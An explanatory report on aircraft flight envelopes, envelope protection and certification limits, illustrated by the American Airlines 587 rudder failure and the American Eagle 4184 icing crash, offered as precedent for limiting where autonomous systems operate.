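# Flight envelope protection and aircraft operating limitations as precedents for limiting where autonomous systems operate

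## Flight envelopes, operating limitations and the three kinds of boundary

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes within which analysis and flight testing have shown that an aircraft can fly safely. Outside it, the wings may stop producing enough lift, the controls may stop responding as the pilot expects, or the structure may break. When a regulator certifies an aircraft type, it turns parts of that range into operating limitations, such as a maximum speed or a maximum weight. These are legally binding limits on how anyone may use the aircraft, and the manufacturer publishes them in an approved flight manual.

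Pilots can cross a written limit, so manufacturers have added alarms that warn them near the edge of the flight envelope, controls that grow heavy there and, since the late 1980s, flight-control software that keeps an airliner inside the envelope however hard the pilot pulls. Carmakers now state the conditions for which they designed their driving automation, and AI developers publish statements of intended use. As in aviation, someone has to decide which of these limits the system should enforce and which it should only warn about, and has to know what the enforcement depends on. Decades of aviation certification rules and accident reports bear on both questions, but understanding them requires some physics.

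### Lift, angle of attack and stall

An aircraft in level flight stays up because its wings produce lift equal to its weight. The FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter of the handbook that the US Federal Aviation Administration publishes for pilots, gives the lift equation:

L = ½ · ρ · V² · S · C_L

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed of the wing through it, S the wing's area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord line, the straight line from its front edge to its back edge. This differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose slightly raised meets the air from below, so its angle of attack can be very large.

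Lift increases with the square of speed, so an aircraft at 200 knots has four times the lift it would have at 100 knots if nothing else changed. In level flight, lift has to match the aircraft's weight, so a pilot who slows down raises the nose. This increases the angle of attack, and the higher C_L makes up for the lost speed. The FAA illustrates this with a wing at an angle of attack of 3° in fast flight, 6° in cruise and 12° in slow flight. In the FAA's worked example, C_L rises until about 20° and then drops rapidly because the air separates from the wing's upper surface. This loss of lift is a stall, and the angle at which it begins is the critical angle of attack.

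Stalls relate directly to angle of attack and not to airspeed, as the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* reminds pilots. Pilots talk about "stall speed" all the same, and the term is harmless as long as they remember what moves it. One such thing is the load factor, which is lift divided by weight and which engineers express in g; in steady level flight it is 1 g. If n is the load factor and W the weight, the wing has to produce a lift of n·W. Setting that equal to the most lift the wing can give, and solving for speed, yields the stall speed:

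V_stall = √( 2·n·W / (ρ·S·C_Lmax) )

An aircraft stalls at a higher speed when it is heavier or when it is turning. In a banked turn, part of the lift points sideways, so the wing must produce more total lift to hold height. At 60° of bank, the wing must produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight, so the load factor is 2 g and the stall speed rises by a factor of √2. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots flying straight will stall at about 141 knots in that turn. A pilot who has memorised only the lower number gets no warning of this from the airspeed indicator.

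### The slow edge and the fast edge

Stall sets the slow edge of the envelope, and several hazards together set the fast edge. Airbus names two, difficulty in controlling the aircraft and high aerodynamic loads on its structure. The loads rise quickly because the pressure of the oncoming air grows with the square of speed, so flying 10% too fast raises it by 21%. Another hazard is flutter, an oscillation in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail surface faster than the structure can damp it. Flutter can destroy the surface within seconds and can start suddenly as speed increases, which is one reason the highest permitted speed is somewhat below the speed at which problems begin.

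Speed also affects whether a sharp pull on the controls will stall an aircraft or could break it. Rearranging the stall formula shows that the greatest load factor a wing can produce is the square of the ratio of its current speed to its 1 g stall speed. That is 4 g at twice the stall speed and 9 g at three times the stall speed, the latter far more than an airliner's structure can carry. Certification engineers plot the stall and structural limits together on a diagram of load factor against speed.

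The slow and fast edges move closer together as altitude increases. At 18,000 feet the air has half its sea-level density, so an aircraft must fly about 41% faster to produce the same lift at the same angle of attack. The cockpit airspeed indicator shows little of this increase, because it measures the pressure of the oncoming air (the ½ρV² of the lift equation) and converts it into knots as if the aircraft were at sea level. An aircraft of a given weight therefore stalls at roughly the same *indicated* speed at any moderate altitude. At high altitude, however, the fast edge comes mainly from shock waves, and their onset depends on the Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.

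Airliners have two maximum operating speeds, one in knots and one as a Mach number. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary that uses the Airbus A330 as its main example, the two coincide at about 31,000 feet, and above that the Mach limit applies. A constant Mach number corresponds to a lower indicated speed as the aircraft climbs, so the upper speed limit falls towards the lower one. The FAA uses the term "aerodynamic ceiling" for the altitude at which the falling indicated speed reaches the speed where pre-stall buffeting begins.

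Some boundaries are conventions. The FAA calls it an "upset" when an aircraft unintentionally exceeds 25° nose up, 10° nose down or 45° of bank, or flies at an unsuitable speed within those angles. These figures mark the limits of what pilots normally meet in flight or training, not of what the aircraft can survive, and banking to 46° does not in itself damage it. A designer has to know which kind of limit a boundary represents before deciding how strictly to enforce it.

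### Air data

Pilots and flight computers locate these edges using airspeed, altitude, Mach number and angle of attack. Onboard computers work out these values, called air data, from probes and vanes on the outside of the aircraft. A forward-facing tube picks up the pressure of the oncoming air, and small ports in the side of the fuselage pick up that of the undisturbed air. The difference between the two pressures gives airspeed. The side-port pressure alone gives altitude, and the two together give the Mach number. A small vane that swings into line with the airflow gives the angle of attack.

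All of this equipment is exposed to the weather. A blocked pitot tube produces a wrong airspeed on an aircraft that is otherwise flying normally. Ice in the pitot tubes started the sequence of events that led to the crash of Air France 447, an A330, in the Atlantic in 2009.

### Fly-by-wire

In older aircraft, the pilot's control column and pedals move cables, pulleys or hydraulic valves, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilot feels the air pushing back, but SKYbrary notes that nothing in the mechanism prevents a stall, an overspeed or an excessive bank. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors turn the pilot's movement of the stick into an electrical signal. A computer combines that signal with air data and other measurements, then sends its own command to the surfaces, so it can alter the pilot's input. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire on the A320 in 1988. On an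 Airbus in normal operation, a given sidestick movement commands a load factor, whatever the aircraft's speed, and the computer calculates the surface movement that will produce it. Engineers call the rule that turns inputs into surface movements a control law, and they can add a limit to it, such as a maximum angle of attack, in software.

However, a fly-by-wire aircraft does not have to contain any such clause. Airbus and Boeing both build airliners with computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but they have written different rules for what happens at the edge of the flight envelope.

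### Advisory, soft and hard limits

An **advisory limit** is a written, displayed or announced boundary that the machine does not stop the operator from crossing. For example, Airbus's H160 helicopter gives five to seven seconds' warning of a vortex ring state, in which the main rotor loses lift, but leaves the response to the pilot.

A **soft limit** is a boundary at which the controls resist the operator but still allow the operator to cross it. The Boeing 777 increases the back pressure on the pilot's controls as the aircraft reaches the edge of its normal envelope, but the pilot can still exceed the limit by pulling harder.

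A **hard limit** is a boundary that the control system, when working normally, prevents the operator from crossing. In an Airbus A330 under normal control law, the pilot cannot exceed a fixed maximum angle of attack or a bank angle of 67°, even with full sidestick deflection.

From here on, "envelope protection" means flight-control functions that apply soft or hard limits. Airbus uses the phrase more broadly, to include the H160's alert.

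A limit is "advisory" if the aircraft does not physically enforce it, even if it is legally binding. A maximum operating speed legally binds every crew, but on an aircraft controlled by cables and pulleys it is still an advisory limit, because the aircraft will fly faster if the pilot lets it. A hard limit need not coincide with any limitation in the flight manual or with good practice. The A330's limit of 67° of bank is well beyond the 45° that the FAA already considers an upset, so a pilot has wide room to fly badly, or to take drastic action in an emergency, before the computer intervenes.

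SKYbrary notes that because fly-by-wire can protect an aircraft from overstress, designers can reduce the over-engineering of various components and save weight. Some of the safety margin that the structure used to provide then depends on software, which works only while its computers and sensors do.

Published accounts differ on how easily the protection is lost. Airbus states that all its normal-law protections survive any single system failure and that some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. But SKYbrary's list for the A330 includes a single elevator fault and a single air data reference fault among the events that move the aircraft into a reduced control law, in which it loses its pitch attitude limit and automatic stall protection. The two sources may count failures differently. Boeing's 777 also loses its soft limits when internal faults or missing information from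 other systems force its flight computers into a simpler mode. In each case, the pilot becomes the only safeguard when something else has already gone wrong.

Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. As a manufacturer, Airbus has an interest in this figure, and newer airliners differ from older ones in many ways besides their control laws. The figure also does not help in choosing between soft and hard limits, because Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with such protection.

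### Operational design domains

The counterpart to the operating limitation for road vehicles is the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD made up of many variables, and it works as designed only when all of them are within bounds.

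SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. Levels 1 to 4 have limited domains. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for specifying operational design domains, treats the domain of a Level 5 system as unlimited.

An operating limitation and an ODD both define the conditions within which the maker vouches for the machine, with no assurance beyond them. Aircraft limitations also broadly reflect where the aircraft has been shown to work, since they rest on analysis and tests that a regulator has accepted. SAE's definition of an ODD does not require such evidence, because "designed to function" describes an intention. SAE's 2021 text contains no requirements and does not assess performance. In it, SAE explains that ODD limits generally reflect what the technology can do,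 but that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons such as revenue or risk management. SAE International issued a new edition in September 2026 with reworded descriptions of the levels, in which it notes that the document is not a safety standard.

The boundaries also differ in how easily a machine can detect them. A vane can measure angle of attack. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the feature continues with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but if they stay faded, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over. The driving system determines when the change is serious enough to require that handover. It must therefore use its cameras and software to detect when those same cameras and software are no longer adequate, which is harder than comparing a vane reading with a stored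 maximum.

The University of York, in guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, asks for evidence that SAE's definition leaves out. Under this guidance, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. For a car, that condition may be a stop at the roadside. An airliner at 35,000 feet cannot stop, so its protections have to bring it back inside the envelope and keep it flying. York advises that further restrictions may be necessary if a developer cannot show enough assurance within the conditions first chosen. Aircraft certification is similar in that a manufacturer has to demonstrate any wider envelope it wants in the flight manual.

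## How certification sets an aircraft's operating limitations

To sell a large airliner, a manufacturer must show a regulator that the design complies with a certification code. The United States uses Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a close counterpart, CS-25, with mostly the same paragraph numbers. Under both codes, engineers first work out the forces the structure must survive, then choose design speeds to match. Finally, they set the speeds and loads that crews may use, which must lie within the design values.

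### Limit load and ultimate load

eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, the US helicopter counterpart of the airliner rule, defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service. The ultimate load is normally 1.5 times the limit load. An aircraft must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may deform permanently, but according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* it generally has to hold for at least three seconds without failing. The figure of 1.5 has no single origin. It emerged as designers collected flight data and found that aircraft with roughly that margin flew safely.

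For a pull-up or a steep turn, the codes express the limit as a load factor. CustomsMobile's *§ 25.337 Limit maneuvering load factors*, an unofficial copy of the US rule, gives the minimum as:

n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

Here W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. The result may not be less than 2.5 and need not be more than 3.8. A 20,000 lb business jet must be designed for 2.9 g. At 50,000 lb the formula gives 2.5 g, so that minimum applies to all heavier aircraft, including all the familiar airliners. Their structure must carry 2.5 g as a limit load and the equivalent of 3.75 g as an ultimate load. Under EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* and the paragraphs that follow it, the limit for downward loads is −1 g up to the design cruising speed and shrinks steadily to zero at the design dive speed.

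### The load and speed diagram

An airliner with a 1 g stall speed of 130 knots and a structural limit of 2.5 g illustrates how the stall and structural limits meet on the diagram of load factor against airspeed. At a speed of V knots, its wing can produce a load factor of at most (V/130)². If the pilot pulls back as far as the controls allow, the results are as follows.

| Airspeed | Available load factor | What happens in a full pull |
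|---|---|---|
| 130 kt | 1.0 g | The wing is already at the stall in level flight |
| 180 kt | 1.9 g | The wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g |
| 206 kt | 2.5 g | The wing stalls just as it reaches the limit load |
| 230 kt | 3.1 g | The pull can exceed the limit load |
| 260 kt | 4.0 g | The pull can exceed the ultimate load |

The upper boundary of the diagram therefore starts as a curve that rises with the square of speed. At 130 × √2.5, or about 206 knots, it reaches the structural limit of 2.5 g and stays flat up to the design dive speed. EASA requires the aircraft to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the boundary, and requires the manufacturer to use the same diagram to set the structural operating limitations.

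The speed at the corner is the basis of the design manoeuvring speed, V_A. Under the US rule, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, V_A may not be less than the flaps-up stall speed multiplied by the square root of the limit load factor. A lighter aircraft stalls at a lower speed, so it can also reach 2.5 g at a lower speed. With 20% less weight, the example aircraft stalls at 116 knots and the corner falls to 184 knots.

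At speeds below the corner, the wing stalls before a pull on the pitch control can exceed the limit load factor. This protects the aircraft without a computer, but only against loads from pitching up. The diagram has no axis for the rudder, the hinged surface on the fin that swings the nose left and right. A different paragraph of the code sets the fin's strength.

Both codes set minimum load factors, but EASA lets a manufacturer use lower ones if the design makes it impossible to exceed them in flight. Under its guidance, engineers may count limits in flight-control software, among other constraints, if they can substantiate them.

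### The dive speed and its margin

A gust or a distracted crew can take an aircraft past its intended maximum speed. The codes therefore require a gap between the design cruising speed, V_C, and the higher design dive speed, V_D, at which engineers must also show that the aircraft is strong enough. The simple option in § 25.335 of the eCFR is to set V_C at no more than 80% of V_D. A manufacturer that wants a narrower gap has to justify it with a hypothetical upset. The aircraft starts in steady flight at V_C, drops onto a path 7.5° below the original one and stays on it for 20 seconds. The pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g and may not reduce power or extend the speed brakes until the pull-up begins. The minimum margin is the speed gained during this manoeuvre.

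On a path 7.5° below level, gravity accelerates the aircraft at about 1.3 m/s², so it would gain roughly 50 knots of true airspeed in 20 seconds if drag stayed constant. Drag rises with speed, so the actual gain is smaller.

The margin must also allow for gusts, instrument errors and production differences between aircraft. EASA's guidance specifies a nearly head-on gust of 50 feet per second, about 30 knots, at altitudes up to 20,000 feet. At altitudes where the speed limit is set as a Mach number, the margin must be at least Mach 0.07, or 0.05 if the manufacturer's analysis supports it.

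Envelope protection complicates this calculation, because software that raises the nose during an overspeed may prevent the aircraft from completing the prescribed dive. EASA therefore adds a steeper manoeuvre for such aircraft. The aircraft accelerates through V_C on a path 15° below the initial one, or as steep as the system allows, and recovery may begin three seconds after the warning. EASA also expects manufacturers to plan for failure of the protection. One option is to replace the enforced limit with a written one, by setting a lower maximum speed in the flight manual for the rest of that flight, provided that such failures are remote and the system alerts the pilots to them. An FAA notice republished on FR Tracker covers Gulfstream's request for a smaller dive margin on its G400 because of the jet's high-speed protection.

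Test pilots then fly dives to a demonstrated dive speed to check handling, vibration and flutter. A protection they cannot override may stop them from reaching it. In the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), a working group of manufacturers and regulators recommended letting test teams disable or modify the protection for these flights. The group's manufacturers added that testing requirements could discourage companies from including protection at all. They cited a recent American programme that, they said, left out protection against excessive Mach numbers because the FAA's test policy made it unattractive. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in fewer tests, but enforcing a hard limit does create a real burden, because someone has to find out how the aircraft behaves beyond the limit in case it fails or a gust overwhelms it.

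### From design values to the flight manual

Crews observe a maximum operating speed, V_MO, or its Mach equivalent, M_MO. The airspeed indicator does not show V_C or V_D. According to EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs after it, the maximum operating speed may not exceed V_C and must be far enough below the dive speed, V_D, that accidentally reaching V_D is "highly improbable". Crews may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed in climb, cruise or descent unless the regulator has authorised a higher speed for flight testing or pilot training.

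This sets a sharp legal limit, although the physical effects build gradually. *Air ways jet airspeed limits*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the effects of shock waves do not begin suddenly at M_MO and that exceeding it by a few hundredths of a Mach number leaves control margins intact. It still advises pilots not to exceed the red line in all normal conditions, because doing so always makes the aircraft's handling at least slightly less predictable.

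EASA limits many other variables, such as altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope, to the extremes at which the manufacturer showed compliance. The guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* gives typical limits of 10 knots of tailwind for take-off and landing and a 2% runway slope. Crosswind is an exception. If the strongest crosswind that a test pilot demonstrated was not found to be limiting for the aircraft, the flight manual may give it as information rather than as a limit that binds the crew.

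The manual also lists the kinds of operation for which the aircraft is eligible, such as night flight, flight by instruments or flight in icing conditions. EASA ties these to the aircraft's category and installed equipment. The suggested wording in the manual also makes eligibility depend on the required equipment being in working order. A component failure can therefore reduce the operations an aircraft is permitted to perform, even though its type has not changed.

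Under the engine rules, a manufacturer need not write a limitation for a parameter if the design of the installation prevents anyone from exceeding it in normal operation. The regulator therefore does not require manufacturers to tell pilots about a limit that the aircraft reliably enforces.

The operating limitations are recorded in the Airplane Flight Manual. EASA requires the manufacturer to keep approved material separate from unapproved material, and to write limitations in mandatory rather than permissive language. Yet EASA acknowledges that for many large aircraft the manual has become a reference work that crews seldom open in flight. They rely instead on an operating manual that the manufacturer writes for daily use, which includes checklists and system descriptions. A limitation has to be carried over into the operating manual, and then into training, before it can influence what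 a pilot does.

### Legal force and the emergency exception

Part 25 and CS-25 apply to the manufacturer, while pilots must follow separate operating rules. In the United States, section 91.9 of Title 14 requires anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with the limitations in its approved flight manual and on its markings and placards. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate for a violation even if the flight ended safely.

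Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, paragraph (b) lets the pilot deviate from any rule in Part 91 to the extent needed to meet that emergency. The exception covers the operating limitations because section 91.9, which requires compliance with them, is in Part 91. A pilot who deviates must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

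Suppose the captain of the example airliner is flying at 230 knots and sees a mountain ahead. Pulling 3 g would exceed the 2.5 g limitation and might bend the wings permanently, but it is lawful if no gentler maneuver would clear the mountain, and it stays below the 3.75 g that the structure must withstand. An aircraft without envelope protection does not enforce the limitation, so the captain, who can see the mountain, decides whether to exceed it. An engineer who makes 2.5 g a hard limit decides in advance that no pilot can exceed it on any future flight.

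### American Airlines Flight 587

Relying on the pilot to observe a limit works only if the pilot understands it. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, left John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York for Santo Domingo with 260 people on board. Shortly after take-off it flew twice into wake turbulence, the swirling air that another aircraft leaves behind it. During the second encounter, the first officer, who was flying, rapidly pushed the left and right rudder pedals in alternation several times. The fin and rudder broke off and fell into Jamaica Bay, about a mile from the main wreckage, and then the engines separated. The aircraft crashed into the Belle Harbor neighbourhood of Queens, killing everyone on board and five people on the ground.

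The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) attributed the accident to loads above the fin's ultimate design load, which the first officer had created by "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". The ultimate design load was the most that the certification code required the fin to bear. The aircraft was flying below its design manoeuvring speed at the time.

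The danger came from the sequence of inputs. When a pilot pushes one pedal, the rudder pushes the tail sideways and the nose swings round. The aircraft briefly swings past the angle at which it would settle, and the air strikes the fin at a large angle from the side. That air pushes the tail back towards the centre while the rudder is still pushing it outwards, so the two forces partly cancel. If the pilot reverses the pedals at this point, both forces act in the same direction and their loads on the fin add up. The aircraft also swings back faster and further, so the angle is even larger at the next reversal.

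The certification rule on rudder loads did not cover alternating pedal inputs, so an aircraft could comply fully and still lose its fin if a pilot made them. FAA's *AC 25.353-1* dates the rule, paragraph 25.351, to 1965. Under the rule, the engineer assumes that the pilot pushes one pedal fully from straight flight, lets the aircraft swing out and settle, and then returns the pedal to neutral.

Pilots had little chance of learning this from the flight manual. Under the earlier US wording, preserved in RisingUp's *Sec. 25.1583 Operating limitations*, they had to confine full use of rudder and ailerons to speeds below the manoeuvring speed. Strictly read, this forbids full inputs above that speed and leaves open what happens below it. But it is easily misread to mean that any control movement is safe below the manoeuvring speed. In a 2010 rule published on govinfo, the FAA said the NTSB's investigation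 had found that many pilots might misunderstand what the speed means.

The NTSB named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and parts of American Airlines' upset-recovery training programme as contributing factors. AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007) recounts that American blamed the rudder design and Airbus blamed the training, in a dispute that went back partly to a 1997 incident. Investigators thought that pilots of large airliners should use the rudder only for crosswind landings and engine failures.

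The A300-600 had movable mechanical stops that reduced how far the rudder and pedals could travel as speed rose. The stops limited the size of each input but not how many the pilot made or how quickly, and at high speed a small foot movement was enough to reach them. For aircraft with such stops, the NTSB suggested increasing the pedal forces, which would have acted as a soft limit by making quick alternating inputs harder.

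### The new wording and the new load rule

The FAA changed the wording of the flight manual in August 2010, and EASA's current guidance has similar text. The manual must still restrict full control inputs to speeds below the manoeuvring speed. It now also includes a warning that rapid, large, alternating inputs, or full inputs in more than one axis at once, can cause structural failure at any speed, even below the manoeuvring speed.

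According to the FAA, wording and training did not solve the problem. Its *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) describes a worldwide survey of airline pilots that the agency sponsored in 2006. Respondents used the rudder more often than the FAA's experts had expected, and some reported reversals. Despite specific training, many did not know that they should avoid reversals even below the manoeuvring speed.

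In-flight measurements supported the survey. During an Interflug flight in 1991, pedal reversals loaded the fin to 1.55 times its limit load. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, eight reversals loaded the fin to 1.53 times its limit load. Both figures exceed the ultimate load, and both aircraft survived only because their fins were stronger than the code required. In 2008 an Air Canada crew made four reversals and exceeded the limit load by 29%. The FAA cites the Air Canada case and a milder one from 2005 as evidence that reversals continued despite new training and manual changes. Both cases happened before the 2010 wording, so they cannot show whether it works.

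The FAA concluded that training could not prevent every pedal reversal and that the structure should survive them. Under its new paragraph 25.353, a manufacturer must assume that the pilot pushes one pedal fully, makes three full reversals, each at the moment of greatest sideways swing, and then returns the pedals to neutral. Because such a sequence is rare, the rule treats the resulting load as an ultimate load, without the usual safety factor of 1.5. EASA, which had adopted a similar rule in 2018, suggests assuming that the first push takes no more than 0.2 seconds and each full reversal 0.4 seconds.

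Airbus and the business-jet maker Textron asked the FAA to require a test with one reversal instead of three. They argued that one reversal would cover every known event except Flight 587, whose aircraft they considered unusual. They also argued that the stricter test could add weight and that better training would be more effective. The FAA replied that pilots had made multiple reversals in five known events and that loads keep growing after the first reversal. Data from the manufacturers in the FAA's advisory group supported the choice of three, showing little further increase in loads after the third.

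Most of that group preferred requiring strength to requiring particular systems, such as fly-by-wire, because they did not want the regulator to dictate the design. Manufacturers can still use software to comply. EASA's guidance lets them calculate the loads with the flight computers in their normal control law, provided that crews have a procedure to follow if they lose the function. If the crew would not notice the loss, its probability must be below 1 in 1,000.

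The FAA's rule took effect on 23 January 2023. It covers only aircraft with powered rudders, and applies to new type certificates and possibly to some modified designs. It does not require stronger fins on aircraft already in service, whose crews still have to know not to press the left and right rudder pedals alternately.

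## Certified weather conditions and their gaps

The icing rules left out some of the weather that aircraft fly through, much as the old rule on rudder loads left out something that pilots did. Approval for flight in icing conditions is the part of an airliner's certification most like a car's operational design domain, because it describes the environment in which the aircraft has to work. To obtain it, the manufacturer shows that the aircraft can fly safely in clouds with certain properties.

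Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0°C. These supercooled droplets freeze when they strike an aircraft. The ice adds weight and drag and changes the shape of the wing, which then stalls at a smaller angle of attack. Manufacturers therefore build wings with heated leading edges or, on many propeller aircraft, cover the leading edges with rubber boots that inflate to break off the ice.

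### The two icing envelopes

Under Appendix C of Part 25, engineers have to plan for icing in two kinds of cloud. "Continuous maximum" icing covers widespread layers of cloud with a moderate amount of water, and "intermittent maximum" icing covers cumulus clouds, which hold more water but take an aircraft less time to cross.

| | Continuous maximum | Intermittent maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet diameter | 15–40 micrometres (µm) | 15–50 µm |
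| Highest liquid water content | 0.8 g/m³ | About 2.9 g/m³ |
| Lowest temperature | −30°C | −30°C, possibly −40°C |
| Highest altitude | 22,000 ft | 22,000 ft, possibly 30,000 ft |
| Standard width of cloud | 17.4 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |

The highest water contents apply only to the smallest droplets at temperatures near freezing. In the continuous envelope at 0°C, engineers assume 0.8 g/m³ for 15 µm droplets but about 0.15 g/m³ for 40 µm droplets. At −30°C, the figure for 15 µm droplets falls to about 0.2 g/m³. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), engineers multiply these values by a correction factor if the cloud is wider or narrower than the standard 17.4 miles.

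The Flight Safety Foundation traces the icing envelopes to work in the 1940s by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. A NACA technical note on the website Icing Analysis recommends values for designers of ice protection, with separate classes for short and long exposures. The shortest class uses a distance of half a mile because the most severe conditions were believed to stay roughly uniform over about that distance. According to SKYbrary's *Icing Certification*, the engineering standard has kept broadly the same form since 1955, before jet airliners entered service in the United States.

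### What icing approval establishes

A US operating rule for large aircraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 125*, requires the manufacturer to include procedures for the ice protection equipment in the flight manual, show by analysis that the equipment is adequate for each component, and demonstrate in tests that the aircraft can operate safely in continuous and intermittent maximum icing. The approval therefore covers the two envelopes of Appendix C but gives no assurance about drops larger than those envelopes include or about clouds of ice crystals.

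A pilot approved for "flight in icing conditions" cannot easily tell from the cockpit whether the conditions are within the certified limits. Pilots generally treat any visible moisture at temperatures near or below freezing as icing conditions and switch on the ice protection. They can read the temperature and altitude and stay within those limits, but airliners do not normally carry the instruments that research aircraft use to measure droplet diameter and liquid water content.

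### American Eagle Flight 4184

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72, was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago. According to AOPA's *Wx Watch*, it spent between 24 and 32 minutes in a holding pattern. While descending to a newly assigned altitude of 8,000 feet, it suddenly rolled without a command from the pilots. It dived into a soybean field near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

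The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) attributed the loss of control to a ridge of ice that had formed behind the de-icing boots. The aircraft had been flying in freezing drizzle. The FAA measures the drops in freezing drizzle and freezing rain by their median volume diameter, the size at which half of the water is in larger drops. The median volume diameter is between 50 and 300 µm in freezing drizzle and greater in freezing rain. A 200 µm drop has five times the diameter of a 40 µm drop and 125 times its mass.

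Small droplets tend to follow the air around the wing, and those that hit it strike near the leading edge, where the boots are. Heavier drops cannot change direction as quickly, so they also strike further back. AOPA says that large droplets also run back along the surface before they freeze. Either way, ice can collect where the boots cannot remove it.

On Flight 4184 the ridge lay ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips that roll the aircraft. The ATR's ailerons had no hydraulic power and were connected mechanically to the pilots' control wheels. In normal flight, the air pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral. Behind the ridge, the airflow separated from the wing and pulled the aileron further out instead, which the NTSB calls an "aileron hinge moment reversal". The crew had extended the flaps in the hold, which lowered the angle of attack. Retracting them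 in the descent raised it again and made the reversal more likely.

The ATR 72 had equipment for detecting ice, including a probe on which the pilots could see it build up. This equipment could show only that ice was forming, which the crew would expect even in conditions the aircraft was approved for. It did not measure drop size, so the pilots had no instrument to show that they had left the certified envelope, and their legal duty to respect the aircraft's limitations could not protect them.

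### The dispute over the cause

In its 1996 report, the NTSB put much of the blame on ATR for not fully disclosing to airlines what it already knew about how freezing precipitation affected the aircraft's stability and control, and for not putting adequate information in its manuals and training programmes. The board also blamed the French aviation regulator for inadequate oversight and for failing to pass on information about earlier incidents. It listed the FAA's failure to ensure that its icing requirements accounted for hazards outside Appendix C among the contributing causes.

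France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, objected that the accident resulted from prolonged flight in freezing drizzle and rain "well beyond the certification envelope for all aircraft". It argued that regulators and industry worldwide had underestimated freezing drizzle, and that neither the French nor the American bodies that examined earlier incidents had foreseen how ice would affect the ailerons.

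The French regulator and ATR later petitioned the NTSB to reconsider its report, while American Eagle and the US pilots' union opposed them. The board then revised its statement of the cause, describing the drops as exceeding the certification envelope in size and water content and moving the failures of ATR and the regulators to the contributing factors.

The two sides disagreed more about responsibility than about physics. If nobody could have foreseen the aileron's behaviour, the fault lay mainly in an incomplete envelope. But if ATR had relevant evidence from earlier incidents, pilots needed it even though the conditions were outside the envelope. The NTSB's argument is stronger here, because a manufacturer that learns how its aircraft fails in conditions crews may enter by accident has a reason to tell them, even if it never promised that the aircraft would work there.

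### From droplet size to visible signs

In 1996 the FAA issued airworthiness directives (binding orders for aircraft already in service) covering a range of propeller aircraft with boots and unpowered ailerons. The directives added visual signs of severe icing to the flight manuals, so pilots could now see when they had reached the limit and obey it. Crews who saw these signs had to ask air traffic control for priority to leave the area. On the ATR, one sign was ice over much of the unheated part of a cockpit side window.

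These signs, such as ice on a side window, appear only after the aircraft has entered the dangerous conditions, and the crew still has to look for them. A limit of this kind works only if the aircraft stays controllable from the time a sign appears until the aircraft reaches clear air. Pilots also have to leave some harmless conditions, because ice on a window is a cruder guide than an instrument that measures drops.

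### The 2014 rule

The FAA did not extend the certification rules themselves until November 2014, when its final rule added supercooled large drops in a new Appendix O. The appendix covers freezing drizzle up to 22,000 feet and freezing rain up to 12,000 feet. The eCFR text describes these conditions by altitude, extent, temperature, liquid water content and how the water is distributed across drop sizes.

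That distribution corrects a weakness in the older envelopes, which used a single average diameter to represent the whole cloud. If 80% of a cloud's water is in 20 µm droplets and the other 20% is in 200 µm drops, the median volume diameter is still 20 µm. That is well inside the old envelope, even though a fifth of the water is in drops that could freeze behind the boots. Appendix O therefore includes conditions with a median diameter below 40 µm as well as above it. It also defines the ice shapes that engineers must use when testing performance and handling.

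Section 25.1420 gives a manufacturer three ways to comply:

- It can show that the aircraft operates safely throughout the conditions in Appendix O.
- It can select part of those conditions and show safe operation there. The aircraft must then have a means of detecting that it has gone beyond that part, and must be able to leave all icing safely.
- It can seek no approval for sustained flight in large drops. The aircraft must still have a means of detecting them, and must be able to fly safely until it has left all icing.

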